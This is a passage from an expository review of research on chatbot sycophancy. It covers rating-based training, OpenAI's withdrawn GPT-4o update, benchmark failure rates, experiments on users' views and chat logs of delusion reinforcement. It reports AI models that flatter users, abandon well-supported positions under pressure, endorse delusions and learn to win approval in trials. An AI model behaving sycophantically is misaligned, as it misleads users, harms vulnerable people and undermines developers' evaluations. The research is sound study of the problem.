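A chatbot does not learn from its users during a conversation, but developers can use their ratings to train the next version. This creates a second feedback loop, which takes months and involves everyone who rates replies. In terms of the opinion-dynamics models above, this loop changes the gain for all users at once.

Kirk and colleagues measured both how training on people's ratings affects a chatbot's sycophancy and how sycophancy relates to the ratings people give. They had trained two of their four versions of Llama on ratings collected from the same group of people two years earlier. Those two versions' replies scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the other two's. Participants, who didn't know which version they were talking to, rated conversations 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, after allowing for length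 and other traits.

Participants rated the trained versions 4 to 6 points above the original model. By a rough calculation, the sycophancy added by training accounted for about 1.1 of those points. Most of the increase came from other improvements in the replies. The trained versions also gave longer and more specific answers, and specificity alone had about twice the effect of sycophancy.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed the effects of this loop in a product with 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. It later added that the update had combined changes to the use of feedback,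 memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Jain and colleagues' results make it plausible that memory contributed.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers were told to check tone and style but were not told to check for sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly off, but a successful trial with a small share of users persuaded the company to go ahead.

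That trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just introduced training on the same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well. Public complaints stopped this feedback loop instead, and OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts to reduce sycophancy.

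### Models in late 2026

Sycophancy remains common in newer models, at least under pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were current in September 2026. In each of 390 scenarios, a simulated user sent five messages and adapted them to the assistant's replies. In the paper's running example, a user is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. The assistant should point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. It fails if it starts calling the delay deliberate because the user insists without offering new evidence.

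Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of the scenarios, GPT-6-Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more. The most common failure was giving up a well-supported position under pressure, which happened in 33% of conversations on average. In 16%, the assistant gave more praise or blame than the facts supported. Some of these replies may have amplified the user's view, but the researchers compared them with the evidence, not with the strength of the user's opinion.

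These rates do not show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose scenarios partly for making a model fail. They wrote two versions of each scenario and tried both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models. If it failed on only one version, they kept that one. They also report that 94% of the failures came after the assistant's first reply. But four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of the failures would fall there if they were spread evenly across replies. Failures are therefore more common later in a conversation, but the increase is smaller than it first appears.

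A simple instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The instruction also made the models' replies colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios that tested whether the assistant acknowledged the user's feelings and choices, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

The researchers then wrote a longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth, and tested it on four models. With it, Gemini was sycophantic in 24.9% of scenarios and GPT-6-Astra in 8.2%, and none of the four models' replies became colder. The researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, a developer can evidently reduce the user's influence on the assistant a good deal without retraining the model.

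## Controlled experiments with short conversations

Most assistants adjust to what a user thinks, but the loop is complete only if users also change their views in response. To test whether they do, researchers randomly assign people to talk to different chatbots, or to none, and compare their views afterwards. Because the assignment is random, pre-existing differences between people cannot explain a systematic gap between the groups.

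Four teams have run large experiments of this kind. Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political attitudes, Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, and Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The teams used different chatbots and different comparison conditions, which may explain why their results seem to contradict one another.

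| Study | Chatbot | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to agree | Chat about pets | Extremity | +2.68 points |
| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about pets | Extremity | Not significant |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorses the user's actions | Chatbot that disapproves | Feeling in the right, from 1 to 7 | +1.03 |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Given no position | Recording one's own views | Opinion of feminism, from 0 to 10 | 0.37 toward the feminist end |
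| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No chat | Gap between people with opposite leanings | −0.22 standard deviations |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence | No chat | Gap between people with opposite leanings | −0.03, not significant |

### Chatbots told to agree

The clearest evidence that agreement can make people more extreme comes from three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, whose setup Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. Depending on the group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate the participant's view, told it to question that view, or didn't tell it which side to take. In a control group, it talked about owning cats and dogs.

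In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and separated the effect of facts from that of validation.

Iyer reports that, compared with the conversation about pets, the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points and the disagreeing one lowered it by 2.28. Accounts differ on how consistent these effects were. Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that disagreeing chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty, while Conlon and Schwardmann write that the instructed chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Both could be right, since the abstract summarises three experiments together and an effect may have been absent from some of them.

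The control group shows that chatting with an AI, or answering the same questions twice, did not produce the increase. But control participants talked about cats and never stated a view on guns, so the comparison doesn't rule out the effect that Brauer and colleagues found in discussion groups, where people became more extreme by repeatedly stating their own views. Participants who discussed gun control with the default chatbot also had to express their views, however, and their extremity did not rise significantly. Expressing a view a few times therefore probably explains little of the increase.

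The control group in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment provides a more direct check, because its members recorded a short statement of their views on feminism instead of talking to a chatbot. Two people who started one point apart ended 1.02 points apart on average (standard error 0.03), so stating an opinion once had no detectable effect on extremity.

### Personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested agreement about personal conflicts, where people have more at stake. They ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight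 turns. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on the seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the other participants.

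The effect on how much participants felt they were in the right was much larger in the imagined conflicts. Approximate average ratings, calculated from the published differences and percentages, suggest why.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a critical reply or chatbot | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| After a sycophantic reply or chatbot | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
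| Difference | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the variation in the effect comes from the first row, presumably because people find it easier to accept that they were wrong in a quarrel that never happened to them.

Every group in the experiments received advice, so the results don't show whether the sycophantic chatbot raised participants' confidence, the critical one lowered it, or both. If participants who recalled a real quarrel would have rated themselves at 5.2 before talking to anyone, the sycophantic chatbot changed nothing and the critical one lowered their confidence. If they would have started at 4.2, the whole effect came from the sycophantic chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral baseline, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

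This experiment shows that a more critical chatbot would lead to more apologies, which is useful to someone deciding how to design one. Testing the loop requires a different comparison, with users who had no conversation or one about something else, to find out whether talking to the chatbot moves users beyond where they would otherwise have been.

The choice of conflicts may also have made people easier to influence. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous, relatively minor conflicts, partly so that participants' beliefs could change and partly to avoid upsetting them. People may hold firmer views about a divorce than about a disagreement with a flatmate.

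The rating of being "in the right" also mixes extremity with certainty. A participant who moves from 4 to 5 might believe they behaved better than they first thought, or might hold the same view with less doubt.

### Default assistants and decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann directly compared decisions made after talking to a chatbot with decisions made without one. The chatbot had no instructions to agree with participants. Each participant faced ten of the 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in shares, how many boring counting jobs to do for pay, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. After stating which way they were leaning, participants either decided at once or first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes.

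In most of the conversations, the chatbot mainly supported the participant's leaning but added a point for the other side. For example, when one participant leaned toward taking on more counting jobs, the chatbot replied that this could increase their earnings, but that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected.

Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After people talked to the default chatbot, the gap was about 0.81, roughly a fifth smaller. Both sides moved toward the middle by similar amounts. The estimated effect was in this direction for 25 of the 30 decisions and statistically significant for ten. The chatbot seemed to push people apart on just one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and that result was only marginally significant.

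This result surprised researchers in the field. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and most of them apparently assumed that its effect on people's choices would follow from this. Only 10% expected it to bring people's choices closer together as much as it did.

The more sycophantic chatbot moderated people less than the default one did. Some experts had expected sycophancy to backfire by making people suspicious of the advice, which would have made the sycophantic chatbot moderate people more. Only six experts predicted both that the chatbot would bring people's choices closer together and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

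Random error could also make choices look more moderate, because a careless answer from someone near the end of a scale can only land closer to the middle. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sign of this in the three decisions with only two options. In the other decisions, the moderating effect was unrelated to how close people's choices were to the end of the scale. Careless answers would also have made people less accurate, but the default chatbot made them more accurate.

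### A default assistant on a political topic

The experiment on feminism suggests that the difference between financial decisions and political attitudes does not fully explain when chatbots moderate users' views and when they entrench them. Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain to place their view on a scale from 0 (feminism has "not gone far enough") to 10 (it has "gone too far"). Participants in three groups then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, or 16 turns. The researchers gave the model no position in one group. In the other two, they told it to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, though not to persuade anyone.

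The table shows how far opinions shifted compared with the control group. The last column, calculated from the published regression, gives the expected final distance between two participants who started four points apart.

| Position given to the chatbot | Average shift | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no chatbot | – | 4.1 |
| None | −0.37 | 3.6 |
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | 3.1 |
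| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 3.8 |

The chatbot without an assigned position moved people toward the feminist end of the scale. It also brought their views closer together, because those who thought feminism had gone too far moved the most. On these estimates, someone who started three points to the feminist side of a typical participant would hardly have moved. A chatbot that reinforced everyone's existing view should have pushed that person further toward the feminist end and the two sides further apart.

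An averaging model fits the result reasonably well if users give the chatbot's position a weight of about 12% and that position is about three points to the feminist side of a typical participant's. The chatbot seems to have a fixed leaning, like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues found in AI-edited posts, rather than mirroring each user.

The scale may account for part of the narrowing, because participants who started at 0 could not move further toward the feminist end even if the conversation strengthened their view. The experiment also covered only one topic, and GPT-4o seems to have been better at arguing one side of it. When it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the stated reasons of only 24.5% of users who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it defended the opposite position. Frantzi and colleagues point out that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that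 feminism has gone too far.

Default assistants therefore brought people's views closer together on decisions and on feminism, and had no significant effect on extremity when people discussed gun control. Iyer takes the gun control result to mean that default GPT-4 did not behave sycophantically in that experiment. But the experiment on decisions shows that a chatbot can be sycophantic without making anyone more extreme.

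### How one-sided the arguments must be

The difference in effect between default and instructed chatbots may depend on how many opposing arguments remain in their replies. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an average of 62% of the default chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the extra-sycophantic chatbot. The gap between participants with opposite leanings narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations with the default chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 0.03 with the extra-sycophantic one.

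A straight line through these two points reaches zero effect when about 80% of the arguments are supportive. Above that, the chatbot would begin to push people apart. The estimate is rough, and the uncertainty in the second figure alone would allow a zero point anywhere between about 75% and 91%. A comparison across the individual decisions gives a similar slope, in which each additional percentage point of supportive arguments reduces the moderating effect by about 0.01 standard deviations.

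The argument model of Mäs and Flache gives a reason to expect a break-even point. In that model, new arguments leave a person's opinion unchanged if they are as one-sided as the arguments the person already has in mind. A break-even point of 80% would mean that participants already had about four reasons for their leaning for every reason against it.

A break-even point would also reconcile the experiment on decisions with the one on gun control, because the two would show different parts of the same relationship. A chatbot told to validate someone's view on guns probably offers very few arguments against it, so its share of supportive arguments would be above the break-even point. Nobody has tested this by varying that share on a political topic. The break-even point could be lower for people who discount opposing arguments, as in the model of biased assimilation.

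To see whether other assistants are more one-sided, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65% were less one-sided than the default chatbot in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the extra-sycophantic version. One-sidedness has shown no statistically significant trend since 2024. Even if the small upward drift is real, models would take about ten years to reach the extra-sycophantic level at that rate.

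That comparison covers only each model's first reply to a user who mentions a leaning without arguing for it. In the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, assistants sided with users much more often by the fifth turn, after users had pressed them. Participants in this experiment wrote only about 80 words per conversation, so they could not have pressed the chatbot very hard. A long argument with the same chatbot might therefore contain a higher share of supportive replies than these results suggest.

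### Facts, praise and agreement

If users' views depend on the balance of arguments, praise and bare agreement should have little effect. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, some chatbots used facts to agree or disagree with people, and others gave no facts. When the chatbots used facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to the disagreeing one, but Iyer reports no difference between the groups when the chatbots gave no facts.

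The result without facts fits poorly with both simple models of influence. Under reinforcement, an agreeing chatbot should make people more extreme even if it gives no reasons. Under averaging, a disagreeing chatbot should draw people toward its position, making them less extreme. Both models therefore predict a difference between the two chatbots, which the experiment did not find when the chatbots gave no facts. The most likely explanation is that people give little weight to a chatbot's opinion when it comes without reasons. They may care more about the opinions of friends, whose approval matters to them, so this result is weak evidence about how reinforcement works in social networks.

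The comparison with facts doesn't show whether the supporting facts made one group more extreme or the opposing facts made the other less extreme. The first experiment suggests both happened, since the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots had effects of similar size in opposite directions.

Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's agreeableness did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. They also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in an AI but left their attitudes toward self-driving cars largely unchanged.

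The tone of a reply and its supposed author also seem to matter little. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human tone and others in a neutral, machine-like one, and told some participants that a person had written the replies. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but sycophancy affected their judgement of the conflict equally in every version. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. In a quarrel, leaving out how things looked to the other person may be equivalent to presenting one-sided facts.

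To test the role of sycophancy, Frantzi and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify each conversation by whether the chatbot had been sycophantic, which included softening or deflecting its disagreement. It classified the chatbot as sycophantic in 98% of conversations where the chatbot had no assigned position and in 87% of the others. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change (estimated difference −0.05 points, standard error 0.25).

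This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.4, so it includes effects as large as the average shift caused by the chatbot without an assigned position. The chatbot's sycophancy also depended partly on how the conversation went, and the researchers treat the result as descriptive rather than causal.

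The estimated average shift also doesn't measure whether sycophancy strengthened people's existing views, which is what matters for the loop. If it did, feminists would move toward 0 and their opponents toward 10, and the average shift could still be zero. A better test is whether sycophancy increased the distance between people who started with different opinions. The estimated effect was −0.13 points for each point of initial distance (standard error 0.09). If anything, people ended up closer together after sycophantic conversations, but the difference was not significant.

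The coding also mixed tone with substance. A chatbot could count as sycophantic if it told an opponent of feminism that they had made a thoughtful point and then argued the opposite. In the gun control experiment, by contrast, the instructions to validate the user's view changed both the chatbot's arguments and its tone. The finding on feminism therefore mainly shows that a flattering, conciliatory manner has little influence by itself.

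### Becoming surer of a milder view

When people consulted the default chatbot about decisions, their choices became less extreme, but they were more certain that these choices were the best ones for them. Certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations in decisions with a correct answer and by 0.12 in the others.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how likely it was that the best choice lay on one side of a fixed threshold, such as above or below $1.50 when sharing $3. After talking to the default chatbot, participants were no more confident that their original leaning had been right. Their certainty was about the milder choice they made after the conversation.

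Researchers might have concluded that these people had become more entrenched if they had measured only certainty, or more moderate if they had measured only choices. Among the people who discussed gun control with an agreeing chatbot, certainty and the extremity of choices both rose.

Some of the extra certainty was justified, because the default chatbot improved accuracy. The extra-sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's guessing game, supportive examples kept people confident in wrong answers. These results fit models of growing certainty better than models in which agreement makes opinions more extreme.

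In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user's mistaken assumption that the chatbot's replies are impartial drives the spirals. The experiments also offer some evidence that people make this mistake. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. In one of the experiments on personal conflicts, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

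### Do users want more agreement?

A chatbot can keep changing a user's view only if the user keeps coming back to it. If people prefer assistants that agree with them, they will hear more supportive arguments over time, and developers will have a reason to supply those arguments. Results conflict on whether people have this preference, partly because the experiments compared agreeable assistants with different alternatives.

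Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. They were also about 13% more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again for similar questions. In the political experiments, participants consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that disagreed, and chose to talk to those that agreed.

The experiment on decisions compared an extra-sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one that already mostly agreed with users. Participants rated the extra-sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, a difference that was only marginally significant. The model affected this choice more than the instructions did, as people were about 5 percentage points more likely to want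 the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

These results are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. They prefer a supportive chatbot to one that tells them they behaved badly, and an ordinary chatbot to one that does little except encourage them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement users like best. If so, competition for users would keep assistants sycophantic without making them more so.

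The type of question may matter too. For many of the decisions, participants earned a bonus for choosing well, which gave them a reason to value useful advice over encouragement. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot loses no money if it tells them they were right. That answer may harm their friends or family, who don't rate the conversation.

Before each decision, participants could also say whether they would rather use a chatbot conversation on it or save the conversation for a later decision. They wanted help more often with complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. There was no sign that they sought advice where it would make their choices more extreme. The conversations moderated people who used AI at least once a week more than less frequent users, the opposite of what one would expect if regular use made people more susceptible.

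Participants in these experiments reported their intentions or made a choice within a single session, so the results don't show how often people return to a chatbot in ordinary life. A small preference could have a large effect if it determined which app someone opened every evening, but people who say they intend to return might not do so.

People are also poor judges of how much a chatbot has influenced them. Participants in the experiment on feminism found the chatbot about equally persuasive whichever position it held, although the measured shifts in their opinions differed considerably. They rated it as more persuasive when it was sycophantic, even though sycophancy had no detectable association with how much their opinions changed. An assistant could therefore change users' opinions without their noticing, or be rated as convincing when it has had no effect.

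### Why one session cannot reveal a loop

All four teams measured the outcome soon after a single conversation on a topic. These measurements can show that replies influence users, but not that users' new opinions then influence later replies.

In the earlier averaging example, the two cases look similar at first. The user starts at 0.3, and an assistant with a gain of 1.5 first replies at 0.45. One version of the assistant then adjusts its replies as the user's opinion changes. The other keeps replying at 0.45, so there is no feedback loop.

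| User's opinion after round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant follows the user | 0.323 | 0.343 | 0.397 | 0.462 | 0.537 | 0.600 |
| Assistant always replies at 0.45 | 0.323 | 0.338 | 0.362 | 0.373 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

After the first round, the two users have exactly the same opinion, because the assistant has not yet responded to any change. After five rounds, about the length of a conversation in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, their opinions differ by 0.035, or less than 2% of a scale from −1 to 1. An experiment would need very many participants to detect this difference. After 20 rounds, it is more than four times as large.

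Researchers could isolate the loop by randomly assigning people to these two kinds of assistant and measuring their opinions several times. None of the four experiments made this comparison. Instructing an assistant to agree or disagree is useful for testing whether agreement affects users, but it also fixes part of the assistant's behaviour, so the experiment can't show how far an ordinary assistant would have followed a user who was becoming more extreme.

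Repeating a short experiment on different topics doesn't solve the problem. Among participants who made ten decisions, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five and 0.24 in the last five, which is not a clear trend. But each decision was on a new topic, so someone who discussed an investment and then a question about sharing money didn't start the second conversation with an opinion strengthened by the first.

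The effect of regular use also depends on how much of each change lasts until the next conversation. Suppose someone talks to an agreeing chatbot once a week, and each conversation adds 2.68 points of extremity, as in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. If half of the accumulated change fades before the next conversation, the total levels off at about 5.4 points. If only a tenth fades, it levels off at about 27. Measuring extremity after the first conversation would show an increase of 2.68 in both cases.

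## Evidence from weeks of use: a trial, chat logs and case reports

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had GPT-4o argue for assigned positions on political issues relevant to Britain. When they contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained.

If the effect faded at a steady rate, it lost about a fifth of its size every week. At that rate, the weekly conversations in the earlier example, which each add 2.68 points of extremity, would produce a total of about 11 points after eight conversations and level off at 13 to 15. That would be a large effect, but the calculation assumes that the eighth conversation on a subject adds as much as the first and that the effect of agreement lasts as long as the effect of persuasion.

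Repeated conversations may have little effect to build on, because a single one may not make people more confident in their views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI instructed to either strengthen or weaken their stated views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could increase it. Rathje and colleagues did find that people became more certain after talking to chatbots told to agree, so the evidence conflicts even for a single conversation.

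### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest trial so far, an eight-week study that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

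Eight weeks of covert argument from a biased chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. This was less than a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation devoted to the policy, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The most likely reason is that people seldom discuss any particular economic policy with a chatbot, although the covert arguments may also have been weaker. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. The same criticism applies to most short experiments on sycophancy, in which researchers chose the topic and participants had to discuss it.

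The trial is evidence that a steady bias in a chatbot's replies does not always add up to a large change in users' views. It does not test sycophancy, because the chatbot opposed its users' views. A user it persuaded would have moved toward the middle or the other side.

Sycophancy might also bring users back to a topic more often, whereas few people would keep returning to one on which the chatbot contradicts them. If the covert arguments failed because there were too few opportunities to make them, the result is weak evidence about users preoccupied with one idea.

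### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with users, though in conversations about personal problems rather than politics. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long. They discussed situations in which someone was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

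This trial is especially useful because its neutral version let the researchers separate the effect of agreement from the effect of not being challenged. GPT-4o tends to validate users even when not told to, so the researchers used a second request to the model to remove validating language from its replies.

Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, whereas it should have risen if agreement made people steadily surer of themselves. People who talked to the sycophantic version were more certain of their perspectives than those who talked to the challenging one, but did not differ significantly from those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal conflicts, which had no neutral baseline, may have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

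Three weeks of agreement also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person. Of the measures taken at each session, only people's feeling that the chatbot understood them rose. This feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one.

People who used the sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they did not spend less time with other people.

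These changes could indirectly strengthen a feedback loop. In a separate study of single conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss the matter with someone close to them. A user who skips that discussion loses a chance to hear another view. Over three weeks, though, the changes did not make users more certain.

The trial could easily have missed a belief that builds up over several conversations. The chatbot did not remember earlier conversations, and participants picked from a list of 16 topics, so they did not spend three weeks developing one idea. A closer test would keep people on one political topic, give the chatbot a memory of what they had said, and measure both extremity and certainty every week. None of the trials described here did all of this.

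### How mutual amplification might work

Psychiatrists have proposed a more detailed account of what happens when someone does keep returning to one idea. In Dohnány and colleagues' version, a user tells a chatbot about a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it in fluent, confident language. The user takes this as support from a knowledgeable outsider and expresses the suspicion more strongly. Because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, the stronger statement shapes its next reply.

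They compare the result to folie à deux, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The comparison requires only that the chatbot keep writing as if it shared the delusion, not that it believe anything.

In this account, the user's attachment to the chatbot grows alongside the delusion. Users who come to see the chatbot as a friend may return more often, question its replies less and spend less time with people who would contradict them. The researchers acknowledge that direct evidence for the role of attachment is limited. One study they cite found that seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in belief better than seeing it as conscious did.

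The account also explains why some people may be more vulnerable. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so each supportive reply could have a larger effect on them. Many people with psychiatric conditions are isolated, which may lead them to use chatbots more. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

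The simulation of paranoid employees described at the start tested this account under conditions that favoured it, because the researchers had assigned the simulated users different levels of paranoia and given the chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the process is.

### Four influences in chat logs

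Mehta and colleagues looked for the same loop in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of the users whose chatbot the researchers could identify had used GPT-4o. A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if the message expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages.

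The researchers then estimated four influences: the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each on its own later messages. For any message, their model says

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ is the accumulated influence of the speaker's own earlier endorsements, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the other side's. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each one counts. Each time the speaker writes another message, both influences change according to

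new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + new endorsements)

A larger λ makes an influence fade faster. Each of the four influences has its own β and λ.

The table shows how much one endorsement multiplies the odds of another in the influenced speaker's next message. These figures are calculated from the published estimates for an average participant. The half-life is measured in messages by the influenced speaker. The last column gives the average contribution of each influence over the actual conversations, in log-odds.

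| Influence | Odds in the next message multiplied by | Half-life | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.5 | 0.46 messages | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.7 | 0.81 messages | 0.38 |
| User on own messages | 2.1 | 2.40 messages | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own messages | 2.6 | 2.52 messages | 1.09 |

A user has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. Without any earlier endorsements, the average participant's chatbot endorses a delusion in about 7% of its messages. Just after the user endorses one, this rises to about 21%, but most of the user's influence is gone by the following reply. The chatbot's effect on the user is smaller at first and lasts somewhat longer. After the chatbot endorses a delusion, the chance that the user's next message endorses one rises from about 5% to 8%.

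Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was nearly three times as large as any of the other influences. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, it multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven.

Suppose an average user and chatbot have both endorsed a delusion in every message for a long time. By the same estimates, the chatbot has a 95% chance of endorsing it in its next message, and the user has a 72% chance. The chatbot's chance falls to 85% if the user's latest message leaves the delusion out, and the user's falls to 61% if the chatbot's latest message leaves it out.

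An assistant that only mirrored its user would instead follow a user who began to have doubts. Within a conversation, these chatbots acted more like the friend in the earlier comparison, who keeps arguing for the old position. A language model continues the text it is given, and in a long conversation much of that text is its own earlier replies.

Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy as the influence of the user and the chatbot on each other, and conclude that the chatbot's consistency with itself matters more. That distinction may be too sharp. If a user describes a delusion at length and then writes only "go on", the second message does not endorse anything. The chatbot's next endorsement could therefore be counted in their model as an effect of its own earlier messages, even though it may still be tailored to the user's original request.

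### Does the chatbot really influence the user?

To test whether the chatbot affected the user, the researchers refitted the model without that influence. The refitted model predicted users' messages significantly worse. This supports the loop over the simpler explanation that chatbots repeat what deluded users tell them without affecting the users' beliefs.

But a chatbot's message can predict the user's next message without causing it. If a conversation turns from a practical question to the user's theory of consciousness, both sides might keep writing about that theory for several messages. A night without sleep could also make a user express more delusions for a while. The model includes each side's earlier endorsements, which helps, but it cannot account for everything that might have affected the user.

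The labelling may also have exaggerated the chatbot's influence on users. The language model that judged each message also saw the three messages before it, so a chatbot's extravagant claim could have made a user's ambiguous reply look more delusional. The labels were also not very accurate. Of the user messages that the language model labelled as endorsing a delusion, about a third were not judged that way by a majority of human raters.

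The model also does not show a build-up over weeks, because it resets all four influences to zero at the start of each conversation. Anything a user carries over in memory becomes part of that person's baseline. The half-lives describe how influence fades from message to message, not from day to day.

The labels also do not record how certain users were, so it is unclear how their beliefs changed. A user might endorse a delusion more often because they have become more convinced of it, or because the chatbot keeps bringing it up.

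### What the chatbots wrote

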